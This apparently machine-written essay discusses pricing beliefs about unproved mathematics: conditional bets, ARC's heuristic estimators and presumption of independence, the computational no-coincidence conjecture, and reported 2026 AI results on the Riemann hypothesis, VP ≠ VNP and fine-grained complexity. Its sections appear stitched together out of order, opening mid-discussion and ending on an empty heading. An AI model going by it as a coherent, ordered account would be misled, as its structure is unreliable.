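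### Two experts and the same week of results

Refuting a statement can also lower the probability of what it implies. The exponential-time hypothesis implies P ≠ NP, because a polynomial-time method for 3-SAT would refute both. A gambler who had given them probabilities of 0.80 and 0.97 should therefore have lowered the probability of P ≠ NP to (0.97 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = 0.85 when the hypothesis was refuted. Fortnow reports that his belief in P ≠ NP has not wavered. This is nearly consistent with the formula if he was confident enough beforehand. With the hypothesis still at 0.80, a probability of 0.999 for P ≠ NP would have dropped only to 0.995.

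Researchers had derived many other results from the hypothesis, such as that no method finds *k* mutual friends in a network much faster than trying every group of *k*. Computational Complexity points out that these results are not false just because the hypothesis is. If a reasoner's credence in such a result was 0.90 before the hypothesis failed, the same calculation lowers it to 0.50.

The refutation is less informative about EXP versus NEXP. It leads to a slightly faster general method for replacing a search for certificates with ordinary computation. For problems whose certificates take 2^*n* steps to check, the method lowers the exponent of the running time from around 2^*n* to around 2^*n*/√*n*, ignoring smaller factors. EXP = NEXP would require an exponent no larger than a fixed power of *n*.

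It is harder to say how far a price should move when there is no implication. The permanent of a square table of numbers is the sum of all the products that use exactly one entry from each row and each column. The determinant is the same sum with a minus sign on half of the products. Computers can calculate determinants quickly, but in November 2026 Anthropic proved that no polynomial-size sequence of additions and multiplications can calculate permanents. This result, known as VP ≠ VNP, is the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that it does not imply P ≠ NP, because ordinary programs may be far more powerful than sequences of additions and multiplications.

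Theorists had long seen VP ≠ VNP as a major step towards results of the P ≠ NP type, so most of them presumably thought the two were correlated, but they disagreed on how strongly. Fortnow still considered P versus NP far out of reach, and in December he repeated that he does not expect a proof in his lifetime, by a person or a machine. Aaronson had been following the same proof and several others from the same days, and felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far". Neither made a logical error. They disagree about when a proof will arrive, so we will eventually learn whose forecast was better.

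### Bets that nobody can settle

Some disagreements about mathematics have no date on which they will be settled. Fortnow notes that even if P = NP, the algorithm might be too slow to use. Two mathematicians might price the bet "if P = NP, the algorithm will be fast enough to use" at 0.50 and 0.05. If someone proves P ≠ NP, both get their money back, and neither learns whose price was better.

Martín Soto argued in 2024 that this problem affects correlations between logical facts in general. A plain bet on a theorem or a digit of pi is eventually settled, at least if the statement has a proof or a finite computation. But in conditional betting, the gambler prices B both on the assumption that A is true and on the assumption that A is false. Only one assumption can be correct, so the bets that depend on the other are never settled.

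We can often calculate what would have followed if an empirical fact had been different. A physicist can do this for a particle going left instead of right, because the laws of physics stay fixed. Soto's mathematical example is whether Fermat's Last Theorem would hold if the second digit of pi were a 9. No consistent mathematics has such a digit, so there is nothing to calculate. A person who had seen a proof that a 9 would refute the theorem would answer "no", and one who had not might answer "50 percent". The answer depends on how much of mathematics one keeps fixed, and Soto sees nothing that determines the right amount.

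Two reasoners could therefore agree on every settled mathematical question and still have different correlations. Each uses rules of thumb to guess at unproved statements. Mathematical results eliminate rules that predict badly, but they do much less to constrain what the rules imply about conditions that turn out false. Two logical inductors can likewise go on disagreeing about bets whose conditions never come true.

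The amount of freedom depends on how likely the reasoner considers the condition. The bet "P = NP *and* the algorithm is fast enough to use" is still settled if someone proves P ≠ NP, because it then pays 0. With a credence of 0.03 in P = NP, the two mathematicians should price it at 0.015 and 0.0015. Their squared errors would differ by about 0.0002, so a long run of such results would hardly distinguish them. If both had given the condition a credence of 0.50, they would have priced the bet at 0.25 and 0.025. Over a family of similar questions in which the condition held half the time, the results would soon have shown which method was worse. Soto's argument is therefore strongest for conditions that a reasoner considers very unlikely.

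Abram Demski thinks it is a mistake to look for one correct value for such a correlation. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* draws a comparison with early probability theory, which progressed once people stopped asking which beliefs were objectively correct and wrote down only what consistency requires. One candidate rule for judgements about actions is that if a reasoner thinks A would follow from B, and B turns out true, then A must be true. Demski also argues that a bookmaker can make a sure profit from anyone whose expectations about an action's results differ from what they would expect on learning that they had taken it. He had no complete list of such rules, and even a complete list would probably allow many different correlations, much as the addition rule permits 0.9 and 0.1 for every digit of pi.

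### How far reasoners might converge

Soto offers several reasons to expect less disagreement than this suggests. A reasoner does not know which conditions will hold, so it uses the same rules of thumb for all of them. Each time a condition holds, the result tests a rule that the reasoner also used for conditions that failed. If a fairly small set of efficient rules covers most of mathematics, all capable reasoners may discover that set and end up with similar correlations. This is plausible for simple cases, since any competent reasoner will come to treat distant digits of pi as patternless, and so as uncorrelated with elections.

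It is less convincing for complicated programs. The number of possible combinations of facts grows much faster than the number of results a reasoner sees, so evidence supports a shrinking share of its correlations. Soto suspects that adding rules keeps improving predictions gradually, with no clear point at which the set of rules is complete. He is still mildly optimistic, and gives about a 20 percent chance that superintelligent agents who wanted only to cooperate would fail for this reason.

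Two reasoners who can exchange information could also pool what they have learned. They could test their rules on further mathematical questions that neither cares about, then combine the rules that predict best. A more thorough version would merge both sets of traders into a single logical inductor, with starting weights averaged from the two originals, and run it on everything that either reasoner had observed. Merging takes a lot of computation, but it fixes a flaw in the less demanding method, in which a trader may look good only because the other traders in its market were worse.

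Pooling would give the two reasoners the same number, which is useful if they have to act together. It would not show that the number was right, since a pair with different starting weights could pool just as carefully and get a different one. Also, by the time the merged program has learned enough to estimate a complicated correlation well, it may have learned that the condition is false.

When a bet is conditional on the reasoner's own action, the reasoner can settle it by taking that action. A program that picks at random once in every hundred decisions will eventually try every available action, and can then compare the results with its predictions. But this works only for conditions the reasoner can bring about, which excludes conditions such as P = NP. Exploring can also be disastrous. In Demski's example, a program that is certain to explore will eventually press a button that destroys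 the world. Demski would have the program explore only when the information seems worth the risk, so its beliefs about the actions it considers most dangerous would remain untested.

### What ARC needs from a correlation

None of these replies gives every pair of logical facts a single correct correlation. ARC can accept that because it uses correlations as working assumptions in its estimates. Many of these estimates combine terms that ARC treats as uncorrelated, and wrongly treating terms this way can have large, visible effects. Take a million yes-or-no facts, each with a credence of 0.5. If they are uncorrelated, the number of true ones will typically be within about 500 of half a million. If every pair has a correlation of just 0.001, the typical deviation is about 15,800. A single count of the true facts would therefore probably reveal the correlation, even though it is too weak to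 detect from any one pair.

An estimate can be good or bad even when its inputs are a matter of opinion. ARC compares the errors of its estimates with those of random sampling that uses a similar amount of computation. If treating terms as uncorrelated gives a poor estimate, ARC expects that someone could find an argument that explains the error and use it to correct the estimate. This is a hope about mathematics in general, and ARC has not proved it.

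Measured error is a weaker check on rare events, which are the ones ARC most wants to estimate. Suppose two safeguards in a system each fail on one input in a thousand. If the failures are uncorrelated, both fail on one input in a million. With a correlation of 0.1, both fail on about one in ten thousand, a hundred times as often. A test on a thousand inputs would probably show no joint failure in either case. A given safeguard would fail on only about one of those inputs, so the bet "if this safeguard fails, the other fails too" would almost never be settled.

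## How can presuming independence yield an estimate?

Number theorists have long made estimates by treating facts as independent until someone finds a connection. Their standard example is the number of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A number near *x* is prime with probability about 1/ln *x*. If "*x* is prime" and "*x* + 2 is prime" are independent, both hold with probability about 1/(ln *x*)². Integrating this from 2 to one million gives an estimate of 6,247 twin prime pairs below one million.

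Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) gave this rule its name in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. Someone who has estimates of P(A) and P(B) but knows nothing about how A and B are related should estimate P(A and B) as P(A)P(B), and revise the estimate on noticing a relation. The paper credits the mathematician Terence Tao with stating essentially the same rule in 2012.

For twin primes, it is easy to see that the primality of *x* and the primality of *x* + 2 are related. If *x* is a prime above 2, it is odd, so *x* + 2 is also odd and therefore twice as likely to be prime as a random number. Divisibility by other primes matters too. If divisibility of *x* and of *x* + 2 by a prime *p* were independent, *p* would divide neither number in a fraction (1 − 1/*p*)² of cases. The true fraction is 1/2 for *p* = 2 and 1 − 2/*p* for every larger prime. Dividing the true fraction by the one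 that assumes independence gives a correction for each prime.

| Prime | Presumed share | True share | Correction | Estimated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 6,247 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | × 2 | 12,494 |
| 3 | 4/9 | 1/3 | × 3/4 | 9,370 |
| 5 | 16/25 | 3/5 | × 15/16 | 8,785 |
| 7 | 36/49 | 5/7 | × 35/36 | 8,541 |
| All larger primes | | | × 0.966 | 8,248 |

Together the corrections multiply the first estimate by about 1.32, giving 8,248. The true count is 8,169, so the first estimate was 24 percent too low and the corrected one is 1 percent too high. If pairs occurred at random at the corrected rate, the count would typically differ from 8,248 by about 91. The actual difference is 79, which gives no reason to look for another connection.

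Chance matters more over short stretches. Between 10,000 and 10,100, the corrected method predicts 1.6 pairs, but there are four. Four or more would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time.

Overlooking a connection can cause a much larger error. For primes that differ by 1, the same method again gives an initial estimate of 6,247 pairs below one million. It also gives probability 1 to there being infinitely many such pairs, which accounts for chance but not for a missed connection. In fact, the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even.

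Revisions need not all point the same way. Fermat's Last Theorem says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is above 2. For *n* = 4, Christiano, Neyman and Xu presume that being a sum of two fourth powers is unrelated to being a fourth power, and get a 2.8 percent chance that a solution exists. Checking the case *a* = 6 lowers this to 2.3 percent. Multiplying a solution through by a constant gives another solution, so solutions for different values of *a* are related, and allowing for this lowers the estimate to 1.4 percent. Both kinds of number are commoner at the low end of the range, which raises it to 1.7 percent. Fourth powers also leave a remainder of only 0 or 1 on division by 5, which raises it to 2.2 percent. Checking more small cases then soon brings it close to 0. (For cubes the method goes badly wrong.)

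### A program that takes in arguments

The calculations above are heuristic arguments. They support a number without proving it, and further arguments can overturn them. Christiano, Neyman and Xu want a program that handles such arguments as reliably as existing software checks proofs. This program, a heuristic estimator, takes a formal expression *Y* for a number and a set Π of heuristic arguments, and returns an estimate, written G(*Y* | Π). It does not look for arguments itself, but it returns a number even when Π is empty, whereas a proof checker has nothing to report until it receives a valid proof.

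*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, …, √120. With no evidence about any digit, the estimate should be 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 should raise it to 90.5, and a proof that the next digit is 4 should bring it back to 90. Once all twenty digits have been proved, the estimate is the true sum, 78.

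A logical inductor would not raise its probability for the twin prime conjecture in response to the argument above unless it had already learned from experience that predictions from such arguments tend to be accurate.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu list six conditions that a good estimator should meet:

- G(*c* | Π) = *c* for any constant *c*. The estimate of a number written out in full is that number.
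- G(*aX* + *bY* | Π) = *a*G(*X* | Π) + *b*G(*Y* | Π). This is linearity: estimates add up in the same way as the quantities.
- If π is a proof, in suitable form, that *X* ≥ 0, then G(*X* | Π) ≥ 0 for every Π that contains π. This is respect for proofs: no further argument can override one.
- If π is irrelevant to *X*, adding π to Π leaves G(*X* | Π) unchanged.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments leaves every estimate unchanged.
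- If Π gives no reason to think that *X* and *Y* are related, then G(*XY* | Π) = G(*X* | Π)G(*Y* | Π).

The last condition is the presumption of independence. Both it and the condition about irrelevant arguments are still informal, because nobody has precisely defined "no reason" or "irrelevant."

Simple candidates fail. For example, one estimator accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds and returns the midpoint of the best bounds so far. Let *A* and *B* each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about them. The product *AB* lies between 0 and 1, so the estimator returns 1/2, where 1/4 would be sensible. It also returns 1/2 for *A*(1 − *B*), (1 − *A*)*B* and (1 − *A*)(1 − *B*). The four estimates add up to 2, but the four products always add up to 1, so the estimator violates linearity.

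In 2022 Christiano, Neyman and Xu knew of no estimator that met all six conditions. Much of the difficulty is in deciding what to presume when only some relations are known. Suppose *X*, *Y* and *Z* each have mean 0 and variance 1, the covariance of *X* with *Y* is 0.9, and so is that of *Y* with *Z*. Nobody has computed the covariance of *X* with *Z*. If the estimator presumes that it is 0, its estimate of (*X* − 2*Y* + *Z*)² is 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, but a square can't be negative. Presuming 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 instead gives 0.42, which is possible. This repair works for simple patterns of missing covariances. Christiano, Neyman and Xu had no efficient repair for relations among many quantities, and their best candidate estimator, cumulant propagation, violated respect for proofs in the same way.

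### Good arguments and spurious ones

The six conditions might still admit a foolish estimator, so Christiano, Neyman and Xu add an open problem. Take a quantity *X* and an informal argument that its value is about μ, such as the argument about twin primes. The estimator should accept some formal version π of that argument, and

G(*X* | Π) ≈ μ for every set of arguments Π that contains π.

The second requirement keeps out spurious arguments in cases like twin primes, where a large revision would astonish number theorists and any argument that produced one would probably be spurious. A programmer could pass a fixed list of such cases by hard-coding the answers, so a fair test needs cases the programmer has not seen.

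Making an estimator more flexible tends to make it vulnerable to bad arguments. In the 1930s Harald Cramér modelled the primes as a random set that contains each number *x* with chance 1/ln *x*, which yields the uncorrected estimate of 6,247 twin pairs below one million. To allow corrections, one might let an argument prove any property of the primes, and then treat the primes as a random set with that property. Christiano, Neyman and Xu point out that this can produce any conclusion. The primes certainly have the property "either matches the true list of primes below one million, or contains no twin pairs below one million". A random set with this property is vastly more likely to lack twin pairs than to match the list, so the estimate of the number of twin pairs falls to about zero.

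### Choosing true arguments to mislead

A valid argument can make even a good estimator's estimate less accurate. Suppose *A*, *B* and *C* are each +1 or −1, and nothing indicates which, so the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that *A* = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If *B* and *C* are both −1, the sum is −1, and the proof has increased the error from 1 to 2.

That happened by bad luck, but someone can also make it happen on purpose. The sum of a million such terms will typically lie within about 1,000 of zero. But a person who computes the terms one by one and submits only those equal to +1 can push the estimate to 10,000 or 100,000 without submitting anything false. Proofs can't mislead in this way, because a proof settles its question regardless of who chose it or why.

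Letting an opponent reply does not solve the problem. Suppose a third of the terms are 2 and the rest are −1, so that the sum is again near zero. One side submits terms equal to 2 and the other submits terms equal to −1. After 100 turns each, the estimate is 200 − 100 = 100, and it keeps rising for as long as both sides have terms left, because each 2 raises it by more than each −1 lowers it. Christiano, Neyman and Xu also construct a quantity that provably lies between −1 and 1, but selected arguments can move its estimate back and forth between those two values forever.

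A person who knew the submitter was hiding the −1 terms would discount the evidence. The estimator can't, because Π contains the arguments but no record of how they were chosen. Christiano, Neyman and Xu still consider its output a reasonable belief when nobody has selected the arguments to mislead. They also think the worst failures affect only badly behaved quantities. If selected arguments could distort estimates of ordinary quantities just as badly, their open problem would have no solution, since a solution must give an estimate that survives every set of arguments. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues suggest penalizing each argument for the computations it contains, so that a list of 100,000 terms counts as a poor argument. This would help people search for good arguments, but it would not stop bad ones from distorting the estimate.

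### Two of the conditions together

Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, a doctoral thesis, takes up linearity and respect for proofs in a setting where both have exact definitions. A Boolean circuit *C* is a network of simple gates, such as AND and OR, that turns *n* inputs, each 0 or 1, into a single 0 or 1. The task is to estimate *p*(*C*), the share of the 2^*n* possible inputs for which the output is 1. Let *C*[*xᵢ* = 0] be the circuit with its *i*th input fixed at 0. Linearity then requires

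G(*C* | Π) = ½G(*C*[*xᵢ* = 0] | Π) + ½G(*C*[*xᵢ* = 1] | Π).

Respect for proofs requires that if an inequality of the form *a*₁*p*(*C*₁) + … + *aₖp*(*Cₖ*) ≤ *b* has been proved, the estimates for those circuits satisfy it too, whatever other arguments are added. The requirement covers only inequalities of this form because a reasonable estimate can violate other proved constraints. For example, if someone proved that *p*(*C*) is either below 1/3 or above 2/3 without finding out which, 1/2 would be a reasonable estimate even though it cannot be the true value.

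Neyman gives an algorithm that meets both conditions in polynomial time. It collects every inequality proved in Π and adds the equations that must hold between versions of the same circuit with different inputs fixed. It then uses linear programming to find numbers that satisfy all these constraints. Finally, it extends the numbers consistently to the circuit being estimated.

The guarantee is incomplete, because a proof that a circuit's output is never negative does not force the estimate for every individual input to be 0 or more. A separate argument for each input would, but there are 2^*n* inputs. Neyman concludes that we should not expect any estimator to combine linearity with a version of respect for proofs that covers such "for every input" statements. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues point out a more practical fault, which is that uninformative arguments can change the algorithm's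 estimates. The algorithm is therefore not reliable enough to use, even though it meets two of the conditions.

### Errors that the estimator cannot predict

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues looked for a further condition that would exclude such algorithms. Their starting point is that an estimator should be unable to predict its own errors, since it could simply correct any error that it could foresee. They express this in two ways. The first, iterated estimation, applies whenever Π′ is part of a larger set Π:

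G(G(*Y* | Π) | Π′) = G(*Y* | Π′).

The estimator's present estimate must equal its guess at what it would estimate after seeing more arguments. In the example with square roots, the estimate after one proof is 90.5. The proof about √102 will move it up or down, depending on the digit, but the average of the new estimates over the ten possible digits is still 90.5.

The other, error orthogonality, applies when Π₁ and Π₂ are both parts of Π:

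G((*Y* − G(*Y* | Π)) × G(*X* | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

The first factor is the error that remains after the estimator has used all of Π. The equation requires that, as far as the estimator can tell, this error is uncorrelated with any estimate of any quantity *X* that uses only part of Π. If the two were correlated, the estimator could improve its estimate of *Y* by adding some multiple of the estimate of *X*.

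Both conditions are hard to use. A program could satisfy iterated estimation without any reasoning, by recognising expressions of the form G(*Y* | Π) and returning G(*Y* | Π′). The conditions also concern expressions that contain the estimator's own code, so they offer little guidance on estimating anything simple.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues therefore tried a condition about real averages, which resembles Kosoy's requirement that no fast program can predict an estimator's errors. Choose a probability distribution over expressions *Y*, and let *X* be some quick prediction of *Y*'s value. An estimator *f* is *X*-accurate if

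E[(*Y* − *f*(*Y*))*X*] = 0.

This holds exactly when adding a multiple of *X* to *f* cannot reduce the average squared error. Given several predictions, linear regression finds the weighted sum that is accurate with respect to all of them.

The weights can be hard to compute. One test problem is to find the average product of *n* normally distributed variables from their covariances. The answer is a sum with one term for each way of dividing the variables into pairs, and for 20 variables there are 654,729,075 ways. An argument might add up some structured part of this sum. Combining two such arguments by regression requires counting the terms they share, which Christiano, Hilton and colleagues prove is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a 3-SAT problem. They also show that sampling terms from one argument and checking how many belong to the other gives an approximately accurate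 combination in polynomial time, provided the arguments are not near-duplicates.

Their other test problem is the permanent of a table of numbers, and here accuracy itself looks like the wrong goal. For the table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. Different presumptions of independence give different estimates. Multiplying the averages of the two rows, and then by the number of terms, gives 1.5 × 3.5 × 2 = 10.5. The same calculation with columns gives 12, and with the average of the whole table it gives 12.5. A natural way to combine these is to begin with 12.5 and apply the row and column corrections one after the other:

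12.5 × (10.5/12.5) × (12/12.5) = 10.08.

This formula never gives a negative result for a table without negative entries, but it does not meet the accuracy conditions. The regression estimate meets them over tables of random normal numbers, but it is negative for a three-by-three table with one 1 and eight 0s, whose permanent is 0.

Accuracy also depends on a choice of distribution, which seems arbitrary when the question is what to believe about a single expression. For these reasons, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues dropped accuracy as a criterion. They still think that a good estimator should be unable to predict its own errors, but they had not found a formal version that satisfied them.

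### Coincidences that need a reason

The approach assumes that when a presumption of independence gives a badly wrong answer, someone can find an argument that explains why. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a general principle of this kind, that whenever mathematics seems to contain an "outrageous coincidence", something explains it. If 11 percent of the digits of pi were 3s, for instance, Gowers would expect an explanation, though perhaps not a proof. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* takes Gowers's principle as its starting point.

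In 1853, Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes leave a remainder of 3 on division by 4 slightly more often than a remainder of 1. An explanation found many decades later is that primes and their powers, taken together, should divide evenly between the two remainders. The squares of odd primes all leave a remainder of 1, so the primes themselves must leave 3 more often. When ARC discussed this example, mathematicians could turn the explanation into a proof only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

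Christiano, Neyman and Xu believe that mathematicians have found explanations of this sort for a large majority of well-studied regularities, including many that remain unproved. Their judgement is informal because nobody has defined "explanation". Their best candidate for an exception is the consistency of strong axiom systems. Infinitely many proofs are possible, and if each had some independent chance of reaching a contradiction, one of them almost surely would. Set theorists can reply that their axioms describe an orderly way of building sets, but Christiano, Neyman and Xu can't tell whether a good estimator would treat this as a sufficient reason.

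The principle also needs a limit, because anyone who examines enough patterns will find some that look remarkable. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, proposes basing this limit on the length of the pattern's description. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 patterns. If each had a 1 percent chance of occurring, about ten would occur, and none would need a reason.

### The version for reversible circuits

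ARC's computational version replaces "outrageous coincidence" with an exact property of reversible circuits, in which every output comes from exactly one input. Let *C* be such a circuit with 3*n* input bits and 3*n* output bits. *C* has property *P* if no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros.

There are 2^(2*n*) inputs that end in *n* zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs like a random shuffle, each of them would have a chance of 1/2^*n* of producing an output that ends in *n* zeros. The chance that none does is

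(1 − 2^(−*n*))^(2^(2*n*)) ≈ e^(−2^*n*).

With *n* = 10, that chance is about 1 in 10^445. Yet some circuits do have property *P*, such as one that flips every bit. Its design makes the reason clear, since flipping every bit turns final zeros into final ones.

The conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time program V, which takes in a reversible circuit *C* and a string of advice π, such that:

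- for every *C* with property *P*, V accepts *C* with some π whose length is polynomial in the size of *C*;
- for 99 percent of random reversible circuits, V accepts with no π at all.

The advice is the explanation, and V is the program that checks it. V is allowed some mistakes. For example, a circuit that leaves its first *n* bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2*n* has about a 37 percent chance of having property *P*. V must accept the circuits of this type that have the property, and it may accept the rest too, since they share the feature that made the property plausible. If no mistakes were allowed, the conjecture would amount to the claim that NP = coNP. Most complexity theorists doubt this claim, which would mean that every "no" answer to a problem in NP has a short certificate, as every "yes" answer does.

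An earlier version of the statement used ordinary circuits that output 1 on every input. It was true for an uninteresting reason: V could ignore the advice and try a few random inputs. A similar shortcut might exist for reversible circuits, in which case ARC would revise the statement.

Refuting the conjecture requires showing that every fast program V fails, either by missing some circuit with property *P* or by accepting too many random ones, so one strange circuit is not enough. At least for the slightly weaker version in *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture*, where the 99 percent refers only to random circuits without the property, a refutation would also prove that P ≠ NP. This is because if P = NP, a fast program can decide whether any given circuit has property *P*, and that program would serve as V. P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, so nobody had refuted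 the weaker version by then. The original version could also fail if random circuits turned out to have the property fairly often. Hilton thinks ARC would then have to abandon the conjecture, because the property would no longer be an outrageous coincidence.

ARC expects that the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of the standard axioms of set theory, and so can't be proved from them, because no proof could rule out that some circuit has the property by luck. Someone might still find a particular V that works convincingly in practice, which would be a step towards a heuristic estimator. ARC is interested in the conjecture because of neural networks. A trained network performs far better than a random one, and ARC hopes that the network's structure can always explain this surprising fact. If the conjecture turned out to be false, ARC might become less confident of this and change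 the direction of its research.

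## How often have confident beliefs about unproved mathematics been right?

Mathematicians have long believed unproved statements because of heuristic arguments and computer checks, and later proofs have settled some of them. These cases show only roughly how accurate such beliefs have been, because few people wrote down a probability beforehand.

### What a confirmed consequence is worth

Much of the evidence for a conjecture comes from its consequences. Asvin G., in *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, describes a mathematician's opinions as a network of confidences. Proving a consequence of a statement raises confidence in the statement, and disproving one lowers it. The formula for conditional probability gives the size of the rise. If A implies B, then "A and B" is true exactly when A is, so

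P(A given B) = P(A and B)/P(B) = P(A)/P(B).

Suppose a gambler gives a conjecture a credence of 0.30 and one of its consequences 0.50. A proof of the consequence raises the conjecture to 0.60. If the gambler had already given the consequence 0.95, the same proof would raise the conjecture only to about 0.32. In the second case, the gambler expected the consequence to hold even if the conjecture was false, so proving it is only weak evidence for the conjecture.

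For the same reason, a long search for counterexamples can be weak evidence. Suppose the gambler gives 0.50 to a conjecture about all whole numbers and thinks that, if it is false, the smallest counterexample is equally likely to have any number of digits from 1 to 400. A computer then checks every number of up to eight digits and finds no counterexample. The gambler had given this result a probability of 0.50 + 0.50 × 392/400 = 0.99, so the credence rises only to about 0.505. If the gambler had used a range of 1 to 10 digits instead, the same evidence would have raised the credence from 0.50 to about 0.83.

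### Pólya and Mertens

In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, up to any limit of 2 or more, at least half of the whole numbers have an odd number of prime factors. Repeated factors are counted separately, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. The numbers up to 10 split equally, with 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 having an odd count and 1, 4, 6, 9 and 10 an even count. Brian Haselgrove proved in 1958 that the conjecture is false, and in 1980 Minoru Tanaka found that it first fails at 906,150,257. For most limits in the stretch of about 338,000 numbers starting there, more numbers have an even count than an odd one, but the difference is never more than 829.

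The Mertens conjecture concerns whole numbers that no prime divides twice, such as 6 and 30 but not 12. Let M(*x*) be how many of these, up to *x*, have an even number of prime factors, minus how many have an odd number. In 1897 Franz Mertens published a table up to 10,000 and conjectured that M(*x*) always lies between −√*x* and √*x* when *x* is above 1. Computers have since confirmed this up to 10^16. But Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved in 1985 that the conjecture is false, though nobody has found a specific *x* at which it fails.

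A careful reasoner could have doubted both conjectures long before they were refuted. About 61 percent of whole numbers have no repeated prime factor, which is Mertens's condition. If a coin toss decided whether each of these had an even or an odd number of prime factors, M(*x*) would typically be about 0.78√*x* in size and would exceed the limit of √*x* at about one value of *x* in five. This argument was not conclusive, because the calculated values of M(*x*) stay well inside the limit, so the numbers are more orderly than coin tosses.

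In 1942 Albert Ingham found a better reason for doubt, using the Riemann zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + … extended to complex numbers *s*. Its zeros, the values of *s* where it equals 0, determine how the primes are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis of 1859 states that all the zeros lie on a single line, apart from a simple, well-understood series. The hypothesis limits the difference between Pólya's two counts but doesn't determine which is larger. Ingham proved that either conjecture would imply exact whole-number relations among the heights of the zeros on that line, such as one height being the sum of two others.

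Nobody knew of any reason for such relations to hold, so the presumption of independence made them very unlikely. A conjecture can't be more probable than something it implies, so a gambler who gave the relations a credence of 0.02 had to lower the credence of each conjecture to 0.02 or less, no matter how many numbers had passed the test. The gambler would have done this 16 years before Haselgrove's proof and 43 years before the Mertens conjecture was refuted.

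### The results of 2026

In 2026, AI systems settled several famous conjectures within a few months.

| Statement | Common view beforehand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | True | Proved |
| VP ≠ VNP | True | Proved |
| Unique Games Conjecture | Divided | Proved |
| Exponential-time hypothesis | True | Refuted |
| 3SUM needs about *n*² steps | True | Refuted |
| All-pairs shortest paths needs about *n*³ steps | True | Refuted |
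| Multiplying *n*-bit numbers needs about *n* log *n* steps | True | Refuted |

In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. Most mathematicians had expected the hypothesis to be true, and computers had located trillions of zeros on the predicted line. J. E. Littlewood, one of the leading number theorists of the twentieth century, disagreed. Someone with a credence of 0.95 in the hypothesis had a squared error of 0.0025.

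Beliefs about how fast computers can solve problems did much worse. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), the theorist William Gasarch reproduces notes from two years earlier explaining why he believed three of the statements in the table. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to 0. All-pairs shortest paths is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network of *n* points. Anthropic found methods that solve these problems in about *n*^1.9992 and *n*^2.9995 steps, respectively, and OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis.

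Gasarch had also believed the Unique Games Conjecture. It concerns puzzles in which each rule links two variables, so that the value of one determines the value of the other. The conjecture states that it is as hard as any problem in NP to distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the rules can be satisfied at once from those in which hardly any can. OpenAI proved it, so Gasarch scored himself one out of four. A credence of 0.9 in each of the four beliefs would have given an average squared error of 0.61, far worse than the 0.25 from a credence of 0.5 in each.

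Fortnow had remarked in Computational Complexity (2018) that the field had seen no comparable surprise since the early 1990s, only unexpected proofs of theorems that people already believed.

Gasarch's notes show that the evidence for the failed conjectures was thinner than the evidence for P ≠ NP. A fast method for satisfying logical formulas would give a fast method for every problem in NP. But the notes mention no more than 20 problems equivalent to 3SUM in this way, and Gasarch wished for a stronger theorem but doubted it was possible. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in the Unique Games Conjecture or in a stronger form of the exponential-time hypothesis, though he thought a refutation unlikely in the near future. Paul Beame, answering a poll in 2018, found it plausible that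 that stronger form was false even if P ≠ NP.

Some of the refuted beliefs were wrong by very little. For a list of a million numbers, *n*^1.9992 is only about 1 percent below *n*². The belief about multiplication was even closer. Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured in 1971 that some method multiplies *n*-bit numbers in *n* log *n* steps, and David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found one in 2019. Harvey noted in October 2026 that most people had thought *n* log *n* was the best possible. OpenAI's method takes about *n*(log *n*)^(1−κ) steps, where κ is 2^−82. According to Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026), open-source contributors soon raised κ to 2^−14.38, or about 1/21,300. Even with that larger κ, the formula saves less than 0.02 percent of the steps for numbers with a trillion bits.

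A bet on an exact threshold loses as much to a tiny improvement as to a large one. The old conjecture implies that no method for 3SUM takes fewer than *n*^1.9 steps. This weaker claim therefore always deserved at least as high a credence, and Anthropic's method does not refute it. Gasarch suggests retreating to a lower bound of *n*^1.5 for 3SUM, at least until an AI finds a method with a slightly smaller exponent.

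The old thresholds were appealing partly because they were simple. Gasarch considers a "pretty" bound a plausible candidate for the best possible one, but this rule has a mixed record. From 1976 the best fast method for a common version of the travelling salesman problem guaranteed a tour at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest, and some theorists thought 1.5 was optimal. In 2020 a new method lowered that figure by 1/10^36. The rule did better for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers. In October 2026 OpenAI found a method in which the number of operations grows roughly as *n*^2.25. Gasarch thought this exponent might be optimal but never considered that someone might prove it. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reports that OpenAI proved a month later that any method built from the four arithmetic operations needs at least *n*^2.25/2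 multiplications or divisions.

### What VP ≠ VNP should do to P ≠ NP

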